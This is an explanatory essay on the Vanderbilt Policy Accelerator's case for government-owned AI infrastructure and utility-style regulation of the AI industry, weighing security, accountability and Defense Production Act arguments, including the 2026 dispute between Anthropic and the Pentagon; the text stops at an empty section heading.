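# The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's Case for Public AI and an AI Public Option

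## What the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator means by public AI

Public AI refers to programs in which a government builds and runs some of the resources that artificial intelligence depends on, instead of leaving all of them to private companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for Political Economy and Regulation (VPA), a policy institute at Vanderbilt University, has argued since 2023 that the United States should have such a program. Its founding director, Ganesh Sitaraman, is a law professor who writes on regulated industries and was a longtime adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren. VPA's best-known statement of the idea is *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a senior fellow at Harvard's Ash Center. Pascal had spent over a decade making national security and domestic policy in the US government, including seven years at the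 White House.

The meaning of "public AI" has changed over time, even within VPA, and some of the disagreement about public AI is over what the term covers.

### The AI tech stack

VPA's case starts from what the industry calls the "tech stack", the supply chain that runs from chips to chatbots. VPA divides it into four layers. The first is hardware, which consists of the machines that print chips and the chips themselves, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The second is the cloud, where companies put those chips into data centers and rent out the processing power, or compute, over the internet. The third is data and the models that developers train on it. The fourth is applications such as ChatGPT. Each layer needs the ones below it, so a company with few rivals low in the stack has power over everyone above it.

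Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, and Sitaraman examined each layer in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and concluded that parts of the chain were already monopolies or oligopolies. In the version published in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* in 2024, they put Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates Nvidia's chips, and only Samsung makes others as small. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print them, at up to $200 million each. Those figures date from 2022 and 2023. Asad Ramzanali, VPA's director of AI and technology policy, gives newer figures for cloud revenue in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, with Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13.

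The causes are familiar from older utilities. A data center costs a great deal before it earns anything. Customers who want to leave a cloud provider have to rework their software, and some pay "egress fees" to take their data out. Narechania and Sitaraman report that some businesses did not think even a 20 percent discount elsewhere was worth the move. Developers also learn one provider's system and tend to stay with it.

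The model layer is a harder case for VPA. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that 40 percent of business spending on access to models goes to Anthropic, 27 percent to OpenAI, 21 percent to Google and 8 percent to Meta. Four companies with 96 percent of a market are an oligopoly. But OpenAI alone had half of that market at the end of 2023, and an entrenched monopolist doesn't usually lose its lead within about two years. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that this may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader takes monopoly profits for a few months and can turn a short lead into a lasting one, though the shares they cite show that OpenAI has not done so.

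They also grant that open-weight models, which anyone can download, give customers a free alternative. Narechania and Sitaraman had already pointed out that a free model still has to run on somebody's chips in somebody's data center. That seems right, so the claim of oligopoly is strongest at the bottom of the stack. This dependence on hardware is also why vertical integration worries VPA so much. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out compute, offer models and control important applications, so each supplies companies that it also competes with.

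### From public libraries to a public cloud

The remedy draws on an idea from outside technology. In their 2019 book *The Public Option*, Sitaraman and the Yale law professor Anne Alstott defend public options, which they think Americans use constantly and rarely notice. Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the book, *Public options can strengthen society*, describes a public option as a universal, affordable good or service that government provides and that coexists with private alternatives. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* used the public library as an example in writing about the book. Anyone can borrow a novel from a library, and people can still buy the same novel from a bookstore.

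Sitaraman and Alstott did not think a public option suited every industry. In an interview with Robert Kuttner of *The American Prospect*, they said that network industries such as electricity and water might do better with exclusive public provision or a regulated utility, because duplicating the pipes and wires is so expensive. For technology platforms, they could imagine a public "data commons" but saw no clear reason for a public Facebook. The caveat about networks matters for AI because Narechania has argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. If so, the book's reasoning supports utility regulation at least as much as a public competitor, and VPA eventually called for both.

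The idea developed in stages. In November 2019 Sitaraman, Ben Gansky and Michael Martin published a *New York Times* op-ed, "Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone". According to a summary by Salvador Portilla (2019), they proposed a pool of government data open to vetted users, more public money for research, and government AI projects in civilian fields such as health, transport and energy. At the time, they saw data as the scarce resource. By 2023 the focus had moved to compute, and Narechania and Sitaraman proposed a public option for cloud infrastructure, either alongside regulation or in place of it. They said it would "marginally increase competition" and keep compute affordable for researchers and others whose aims differ from those of private firms. Their definition of a public option still had it coexist with private sellers, but added a set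 price and dropped the word "universal". In 2024 Sitaraman and Pascal extended the proposal to national security, arguing that the government should not depend on a few companies for a technology it needs for defense.

VPA released the 2023 paper together with a poll it had commissioned, according to its page *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The survey firm SSRS questioned 1,006 US adults between September 8 and 11, 2023. VPA's report on the poll, *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), put support for a public option that would compete with big tech at 73 percent overall and 69 percent among Republicans.

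Half the sample was told that some policymakers feared limited competition and expected the big AI companies to "abuse their power", and that these policymakers wanted a "publicly funded and publicly run technology hub" as a competitor, "so people and businesses have another choice, if they want to use it". Respondents could support or oppose the idea. They heard nothing about its cost and no argument against it, and "technology hub" could mean almost anything. *New Poll* (2023), a press release from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, described the hub as a "publicly run cloud computing system", though the word "cloud" appears in none of the published questions.

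Another pair of questions in the same poll suggests that a counterargument can reduce support. When asked only whether they supported a team of government technology experts, 77 percent of respondents said yes. When asked to choose between government experts and private contractors, and given the argument that government is already too big, 62 percent preferred the government experts. Among Republicans, support fell from 65 percent to 44 percent. The two questions differ in form as well as framing, so the drop cannot be attributed to the counterargument alone. Still, the 73 percent is best read as a measure of support in 2023 for the idea as its supporters described it.

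### The two halves of the 2024 definition

Sitaraman and Pascal define public AI as both layers of the tech stack that the government funds, owns and operates alongside private ones, and utility-style regulation of the private AI industry. The public investments they want are more public data centers, AI that the government trains and hosts on its own cloud, public data in a form that model developers can use, and many more technical staff on the government's payroll. They do not include chipmaking. They particularly emphasize staff because a government that contracts out the running of its data centers owns the buildings but has little ability to use them.

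The regulation they have in mind mostly concerns the structure of the market rather than what a chatbot may say. Structural separation bars a company that runs essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that use it. For example, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most commodities from companies in which they held a stake, because a railroad that owned a coal mine had an incentive to overcharge other mines. Sitaraman and Pascal would consider similar separation between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. Nondiscrimination rules are milder, letting a company stay in both businesses but requiring it to serve all customers, including its own subsidiaries, on equal terms. Past limits on foreign ownership have required directors to be American citizens and ownership to be mostly American. For AI, the limits would vary with the security stakes at each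 layer. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than nondiscrimination. A regulator can see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business, but showing that it gave a rival slower service takes audits, or complaints from customers, who may be afraid to make them.

VPA has since turned this half of the program into legislative blueprints. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, proposed separation and neutrality rules for cloud companies, measures to make switching easier, and designation of the cloud as critical infrastructure. *AI Neutrality*, published in January 2026, proposed barring model providers from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality between similar customers, or in favor of their own products. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) made the case again in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

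The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran by default on a model from Anthropic. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help their chief competitor. Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan see this as a gatekeeper using a kill switch. One could also see it as a supplier declining to serve a company that its main rival was about to own, which is common in business. Which description fits depends on how easily a startup can switch to another model, and the evidence about the model layer is contested.

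### The narrower definition of 2025

A government could adopt all of these rules without owning any servers, or build a large public cloud without adopting any of them. To describe what governments around the world were already doing, Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, used "public AI" to mean government efforts to develop AI infrastructure at any of the four layers. They excluded regulation because they considered it a different activity from developing resources, and they excluded open-source projects without government backing because no government directs them.

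Their usage is narrower than the 2024 usage in that respect but looser in another. Sitaraman and Pascal had complained that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers access to compute and data, was not truly public because private companies supplied so much of what it offered. Sitaraman and Parek count the same program as outsourced public AI. In the 2025 terminology, a public option is one of four approaches a government can take.

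Sitaraman and Parek cite an even broader definition from a 2024 paper for the Mozilla Foundation by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman. They read it as including any publicly accessible and publicly oriented tool, whoever made it. A volunteer project that releases a free model for anyone to use could be public AI under Mozilla's definition. VPA would not count it unless a government backed it, because VPA's definition depends on who is accountable for the AI.

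### Three cases

If the government gives university researchers credits to spend on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the researchers get compute they could not otherwise afford. Such a program could fit the 2025 definition, but it is not a public option, because a private company owns and runs the machines and the government is just another customer. Narechania and Sitaraman made this distinction in discussing NAIRR, which they wanted to be a "true public option" and not a contract that further entrenches the big cloud providers. The distinction is easy to miss because the industry uses "public cloud" to mean a commercial service open to any paying customer. A bill that gives researchers access to "public cloud providers" may therefore mean access to Amazon. When VPA writes of creating a public cloud, it means one that the government owns.

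A data center that the government owns and staffs, but that only federal agencies may use, is harder to classify. It does not meet the definition in Sitaraman and Alstott's book because it is not universal. Sitaraman and Pascal, however, accept a public option "limited to public uses", and the data center meets their definition because the government funds and runs it and commercial clouds remain available. They argue that it would put some pressure on private suppliers, since an agency with its own data center can refuse a bad offer. But startups and university labs would not benefit directly, so anyone who defends the agency-only version cannot also claim for it the wider benefits of a cloud that is open to the public.

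In 2026 President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the federal government take equity stakes in AI companies. Such stakes are not public options, because owning shares in a company is different from running a service. A shareholder gets a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but the company still operates the data centers, trains the models, sets the prices and decides whom to serve. Researchers and agencies get no new alternative. The closest category in VPA's scheme is what Sitaraman and Parek call state-corporate fusion, where governments act in private markets through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. A controlling stake could in principle become something more if the government used its control to offer compute or models to the public on public terms. Otherwise, the stake may even work against the other half of VPA's program, the rules meant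 to limit the dominance of AI companies, because a government that profits when a dominant company does well has a reason to go easy on it.

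## The security and accountability arguments for public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the United States would be safer if it did not depend on a few companies for its AI. They don't lay the argument out formally, but it has roughly five premises:

1. AI is becoming essential to national security.
2. Only a few companies can supply it.
3. What is good for those companies is sometimes bad for the country.
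4. When that happens, the companies can raise prices, demand concessions or withhold service.
5. If the government had AI of its own, the companies would lose this power over it.

The first premise is the least controversial. Sitaraman and Pascal point to competition with China, the use of AI in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the remote possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. By February 2026 the American military was already using AI heavily. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies had "extensively deployed" Claude, his company Anthropic's model, for work such as intelligence analysis. The second premise, that the AI industry is an oligopoly, is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models.

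Sitaraman and Pascal note that most of the big technology companies operate in China, depend on it for manufacturing, or have tried to enter its market. American investors with a stake in TikTok's Chinese parent company lobbied in Washington against banning the app. Without accusing anyone of bad intentions, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a company will usually push for what benefits its shareholders, and that this will sometimes conflict with national security, which is why export controls exist.

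### Starlink and the power to withhold

The fourth premise covers two kinds of power. One is lock-in, where a sole supplier can charge more because the government has no alternative. The other is the power to refuse service, and the main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls. In September 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Musk had acknowledged withholding service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Sitaraman and Pascal ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy in a major conflict simply because he wants to.

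Glenn Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replied that Musk is not an agent of the government, and asked whether the argument implies that Washington should run its own Starlink. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work in government supercomputing. His question is fair, though a supporter of public options could answer yes. A bigger problem for the argument is that a customer can run an AI model on its own machines, whereas satellite internet stops when the owner switches it off. An AI company's power over the government therefore depends on where the model runs and what the contract says.

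Sitaraman and Pascal also cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and a hack of Microsoft's government clients. These incidents were failures, not refusals to provide service, and a public system can fail too. They are reasons to have a second system, whoever owns it.

Chips are a problem for the fifth premise. Sitaraman and Pascal's public option starts at the data center, so the government would still have to buy GPUs from an industry they describe as having "one GPU manufacturer". Lockwood objects that AMD also sells GPUs, but adds that more competition among chip designers would not solve the problem of TSMC, which makes the chips. A public cloud would therefore move the government's dependence down to the most concentrated part of the stack.

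Owning the hardware would still protect the government against a sudden interruption, which is what matters most in a war. A company that rents out compute can stop renting it, but if a chip maker refuses the next order or raises its price, the chips already in the government's data center keep working. The government would remain exposed when it wants to expand or replace what it has. Sitaraman and Pascal claim at one point that public AI "ensures that national security goals cannot be dictated or determined by private actors". The argument supports only their more modest statement, that public AI remedies some of the problems of dependence.

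### National champions and competition

Many people in the national security world argue instead that because AI matters so much, the country should do nothing to slow down the companies that lead in it. They see these companies as America's "national champions", the dominant domestic firms it relies on to beat China. Sitaraman and Pascal quote several versions of this view. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said that breaking up the American technology giants would let Chinese ones dominate. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who co-chaired the National Security Commission on AI, prefers self-regulation and has said that China is "not busy stopping things because of regulation". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2022 that there was no evidence that monopolies were hampering American innovation, and that a growing conflict with China was the wrong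 time to experiment with breakups.

Defenders of big companies often cite Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, which produced some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century while AT&T had a telephone monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a *regulated* monopoly. The law required it to meet public service obligations at regulated rates, and the profits it earned under those rules paid for Bell Labs.

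AT&T's history is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation kills innovation, but it doesn't support everything Sitaraman and Pascal propose. They also want a competitive industry, and AT&T was a monopoly. They acknowledge in a footnote that others, such as the law professor Tim Wu, think competition would have produced more innovation than regulated monopoly did. AT&T was also a private company, so its history offers little evidence on whether the government should own data centers.

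However, the national-champions objection also has a gap. Zuckerberg, Schmidt and Lewis all worry about rules and breakups that would hold American companies back. A public data center may compete with those companies for chips and engineers, but it does not restrict what they can do. Someone could accept everything Lewis says about antitrust and still want the government to have its own compute.

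Lockwood disputes the economics more directly. Sitaraman and Pascal say it is "textbook economics" that companies with little competition and no regulation will abuse their power and stop innovating. Lockwood answers that AI is one of the most competitive races in the history of private industry, that its companies have no clear path to profit, and that people in it work 60-hour weeks. He adds that AI companies, unlike a water company, face rivals abroad and could move to countries with lighter rules.

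Lockwood seems to be right about models, since the leading company's market share has changed so quickly. But a competitive market does not guarantee that a particular buyer has a choice. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026, even though OpenAI, Google and xAI sold rival models and had them on its unclassified systems. Bringing a new supplier into classified work takes new agreements and considerable effort, so the government can be locked in to one supplier while other buyers can choose among several.

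Adam Thierer makes a broader case for leaving AI to the market in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a process of discovery in which constant turnover shows which ideas work. If the government part-owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He criticizes Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, as well as reported talks between the Trump administration and companies about shares or profit-sharing. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes "soft" nationalization, and prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation to either.

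Neither kind of nationalization is a public option, and customers could ignore a public model that turned out worse than the private ones. Thierer's argument has some force against the public program, because officials would have to choose which approaches to fund. But a bad choice would waste public money without stopping anyone else from trying something better. His argument is stronger against the other half of VPA's program, because structural separation would prohibit some ways of organizing a business.

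### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 of a "quite real prospect" that a contractor would withhold critical products because its leaders disagreed with the government. Lockwood wrote "citation needed" and sincerely asked when a major technology firm had ever done this. He said he could not picture a successful company damaging itself for years to spite one president.

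In 2018, according to Axios, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after a damaging internal fight. A much larger dispute followed in 2026.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions, saying Claude was not safe for such work.

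On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave them three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on strategic goods, to compel it to comply. The two threats conflicted, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

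Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Kat Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's lawyers complained that the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

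In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. But in September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

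Some of this supports the dependence argument. The Pentagon had only one model on its classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Its developer would not agree to certain uses on policy grounds. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the danger much as Sitaraman and Pascal do, arguing that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. The institute filed a brief on the government's side, so the premise has support well beyond Senator Warren's former advisers.

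But Anthropic did not cut anyone off. It declined to sell something it had never sold, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that restrictions on how customers may use a technology are extremely common. Anthropic also had no kill switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technologically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court's majority had a different concern. It said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Kaitlyn Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Any buyer of software faces, to some degree, the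 risk of what a supplier might build into it.

The Pentagon also found substitutes quickly. OpenAI announced its own deal soon after the break, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that xAI had agreed to put its Grok chatbot on the classified cloud. A second private supplier solves much of the problem that Sitaraman and Pascal want a public supplier to solve, as long as at least one supplier is willing.

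The dispute is stronger evidence of the state's power over its suppliers. The government threatened to ban Anthropic or commandeer its product, and it carried out the first threat within days. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a government that distrusted a model could just stop buying it. One official told Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three companies. The government had most of the power in this case, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal describe a weak government facing a few powerful firms. However, it was still using the product for a few months after banning it.

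A public model might have prevented the confrontation. The Pentagon could have used its own system for whatever Anthropic ruled out, and would have had less reason to threaten the company. Better contracts might also have prevented it, at lower cost. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026), argues that the two sides should have settled the terms before signing anything. The Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) proposes that companies lead innovation and governments keep the final say on security, with contracts that specify the scope of use, audits and incident reporting. Neither remedy helps if the government wants to do something that no company will agree to. A public model would help in that case, but whether that is an advantage depends on what would stop the government from misusing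 it.

### Accountability

Sitaraman and Pascal say that public AI would be democratically accountable in a way that private AI is not. Congress could investigate it, courts could review it and the press could report on it. Political appointees would manage its risks and answer to the president, who answers to voters. A technology company answers mainly to its shareholders, which Sitaraman and Pascal blame for problems such as weak protection of children on social media and the mass collection of personal data.

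Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the government has a poor record of its own, including spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk. "For this reason alone", they write, public AI should come with strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They say little about what the rules would contain or who would provide the oversight, which is a serious omission in a proposal to give the same government more powerful tools. Lockwood asks why only public AI should have strict privacy rules when Congress could regulate data privacy for everyone. He also thinks companies are more accountable than Sitaraman and Pascal allow, because a company's share price generally falls when it harms society, though he grants that there are exceptions.

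In the Anthropic dispute, the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, a use close to the abuses that Sitaraman and Pascal mention. The president and his appointees were pressing for fewer limits. Accountability through appointees makes an agency follow the president's wishes, so it offers no protection when the president wants to remove a safeguard.

The courts provided a check, at least in California, because a company with money, lawyers and a legal injury of its own brought the case. If the Pentagon had trained the model itself, the dispute would have been between officials and their own engineers. An engineer could have objected, resigned or perhaps gone to Congress, but would have found it much harder to bring a lawsuit like Anthropic's, and the public might never have heard about the dispute. Public ownership strengthens the government's control over how it uses AI,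 but the public gains more control over the government only if Congress creates overseers who are independent of the agency and can see what it does.

### Who should meet a dangerous system first

Sitaraman and Pascal also have an argument for readers who take catastrophic risk seriously. If an AI system appeared with unexpected and dangerous abilities, they think it would be better if the first people to deal with it were public employees rather than corporate engineers. They give three reasons. The government would probably work with such a system in a closed, classified facility, where it would be easier to contain. Companies have a commercial incentive to release products before testing them enough. And the government has decades of experience guarding dangerous things, from nuclear weapons to disease samples, and is generally good at it.

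Lockwood disputes all three. He says the sites where companies train their best models are at least as secure as classified data centers, because the companies are just as afraid of foreign spies. He knows nobody in the industry who plans to release a superintelligence as soon as it works, and thinks it would cost too much to offer to the general public anyway. On experience, he says private firms aren't allowed to compete to guard nuclear weapons, so "nobody else is on the track". This last reply is weaker than the others, because a record without competitors can still be a good one, and the proposal requires only that the government can do the job.

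The evidence from 2026 on commercial pressure is mixed. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic warned its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, so at least one company has held back a product it could have sold. But PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company filed in October for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, weeks after Amodei argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. Public shareholders will add to the pressure to sell. Governments face pressure too, and a military that fears falling behind China may be tempted to use a system before anyone understands it.

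The closed facility conflicts with the argument about accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal want the press, Congress and the courts to watch over public AI, but they also want the most dangerous work to happen where the press cannot go. Most members of Congress would not see the details either, and people harmed by a secret program can hardly sue over something they don't know about. The surveillance of civil rights leaders and the bulk collection of data both went on in secret for years. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the details of a dangerous system would defeat the purpose of containing it. The usual compromise is to give a few outsiders, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, clearance to see everything. That can work, but it is much narrower than the accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal use to distinguish public AI from private AI.

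The argument also assumes that the government could be the first to work with the strongest models. In 2026, companies build these models and hold them internally before anyone else can use them, though the government has influence over what happens next. Alexandra Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and academia signed a letter in June asking the administration to free an Anthropic model. By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, even as the Pentagon defended its blacklisting of the company in court. But the engineers who train a model have been working with it for some time before officials can restrict it or ask to use it. Owning data centers would not change that order. For public employees to be first, the government would have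 to train frontier models itself or place its own staff inside the companies during training.

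## Public compute and how the government would obtain it

### The National AI Research Resource

The closest thing the United States has to a public option for compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program that President Joe Biden set up by executive order in October 2023. The National Science Foundation runs it. Researchers request computing time, which the program provides partly on commercial clouds and partly on government-funded machines.

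Sitaraman and Pascal do not consider NAIRR truly public because of this reliance on companies. A VPA white paper, *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), also observed that the pilot seemed to run on private clouds, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its partners. Such a program lasts only as long as the companies want to contribute, and it teaches researchers to use the systems of firms whose power VPA wants to reduce. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) recounts that critics raised the problem while the government was still planning NAIRR. In 2021 Amba Kak and colleagues warned that giving researchers credits for commercial clouds would entrench the largest providers. Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford accepted credits as a start but wanted the government to add its own machines, as it has at the national laboratories.

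According to Ramzanali, much of the publicly funded compute in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is at federally funded research centers, chiefly the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The government therefore already has public compute, and "not truly public" is too strong a description of the NAIRR pilot as it stood in early 2026. But the government has much less compute than the companies do, and NAIRR provides it for research, not for general public use.

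The CREATE AI Act would authorize NAIRR beyond the pilot, but it would not settle who should own the machines. Dodge notes that the 2023 version allowed either a government cloud or contracts with private firms. The version pending in the House in March 2026, H.R. 2385, calls for "a mix of computational resources". Dodge also points out that the 2023 bill authorized the program but provided no money for GPUs, so passing such a bill would still leave the chips to be funded. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

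### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

Dodge's paper is about what a president could do if Congress did not provide that money in the ordinary way. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Dodge thinks those powers include buying GPUs for a public cloud.

The purchase would come under Title III of the DPA, which lets the president buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for the government's own use or for resale, to build up the domestic industrial base. A critical technology item is anything related to a technology that the president has designated as essential to national defense, so the definition is largely up to the president. Since 2003, "national defense" has also included protecting critical infrastructure, which Congress defined to cover computer systems. Ronald Reagan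 set some precedent by using the DPA to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics.

Before buying anything, the president must make three findings:

1. The resource is essential to the national defense.
2. Without action under the DPA, there would not be an adequate supply.
3. A Title III purchase is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

Dodge would support the first finding by citing the military uses of AI, and the other two by citing the shortage of GPUs. The law also requires Congress to pass legislation approving the purchases made to address a shortfall if they total more than $50 million. Because this limit is cumulative, the government could not avoid it by splitting a big order into small ones.

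However, a president can waive both the findings and the limit, either during a national emergency or by determining that a shortfall would "severely impair national defense capability". Presidents do this often. President Biden did it in 2023 for printed circuit boards and for essential medicines. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that President Trump issued a series of energy determinations in April 2026 and used the waiver in each.

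If Nvidia has already promised its chips to other buyers, the president could use Title I of the DPA to put government orders ahead of private ones. This requires two more findings: that the chips are scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Dodge's model is the Biden administration's use of the same power during the 2022 baby formula shortage. The government would still have to pay for what it ordered, and Dodge proposes using the DPA Fund, a Treasury account that finances Title III. Congress put $373 million into the fund in fiscal year 2023 and $588 million in 2024.

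Dodge admits that buying scarce chips could displace important private uses. The paper cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that a manufacturer of lifesaving medical equipment might lose out. Dodge expects the problem to ease as chipmakers expand. The size of the order also creates a problem for the legal case. A small order would displace few buyers, but it would be hard to claim that the government could not have bought so few chips normally without disrupting the market. An order big enough to make that claim plausible would do real harm to other buyers.

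The law also limits Title III incentives to "domestic sources", which the Congressional Research Service describes as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. Nvidia is an American company, but TSMC, which makes its chips, is not. Dodge does not discuss whether buying the chips would count as building up the *domestic* industrial base. That question might not deter a president willing to stretch the law, but a lawyer for a displaced customer would surely raise it.

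Dodge suggests an "Executive Order Securing American Cloud Computing Infrastructure" that would direct an agency to buy GPUs under the Defense Production Act (DPA) and open a pilot public cloud. The departments of Commerce, Defense or Energy could host it, as could Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. Alternatively, the president could expand the National AI Research Resource and use the DPA to supply its chips. The cloud might serve mainly the government at first and open to outside researchers later.

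Dodge also wants Congress to raise both the $50 million limit and the Fund's $750 million cap, and to index them to inflation. Otherwise, Congress could raise the limit for GPUs alone to several hundred million dollars and appropriate money to match. Congress has made such exceptions before, allowing up to $85 million for high-purity beryllium and $200 million for electronics that can withstand radiation.

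### What has happened to the law since 2024

Congress has renewed the DPA but has not adopted Dodge's changes. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended them from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and a stopgap spending law then extended them to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The same law bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026), which would probably rule out a new public cloud while the law is in effect.

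A bigger revision, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the powers until 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August no one had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill would raise the Fund's cap to $2 billion. It would also replace the $50 million limit on purchases with a $100 million threshold, above which the government would have to notify Congress but would no longer need a new law.

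This gives Dodge most of the funding changes the paper recommended. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the bill would also abolish the waiver, so the government would always have to make the three findings. The bill would also allow priority orders under Title I, which put the government ahead of other buyers, only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A general shortage of GPUs would no longer be enough.

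Meanwhile, the government has used the DPA for other purposes. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases, but budget rules kept them from specifying in the statute how to spend it. The Energy Department has since offered up to $425 million to upgrade coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In October 2026 it added $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Dodge argued in 2024 that a public cloud would serve the DPA's stated preference for renewable energy, because AI can help find good sites for wind and solar farms.

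Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties use the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. The complaint is fair, but it also partly supports Dodge's argument. If a coal terminal counts as national defense, GPUs probably do too. But presidents can redirect this money as easily as they first directed it, so a public cloud that relied on it could lose its funding after the next election.

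### How much compute the money would buy

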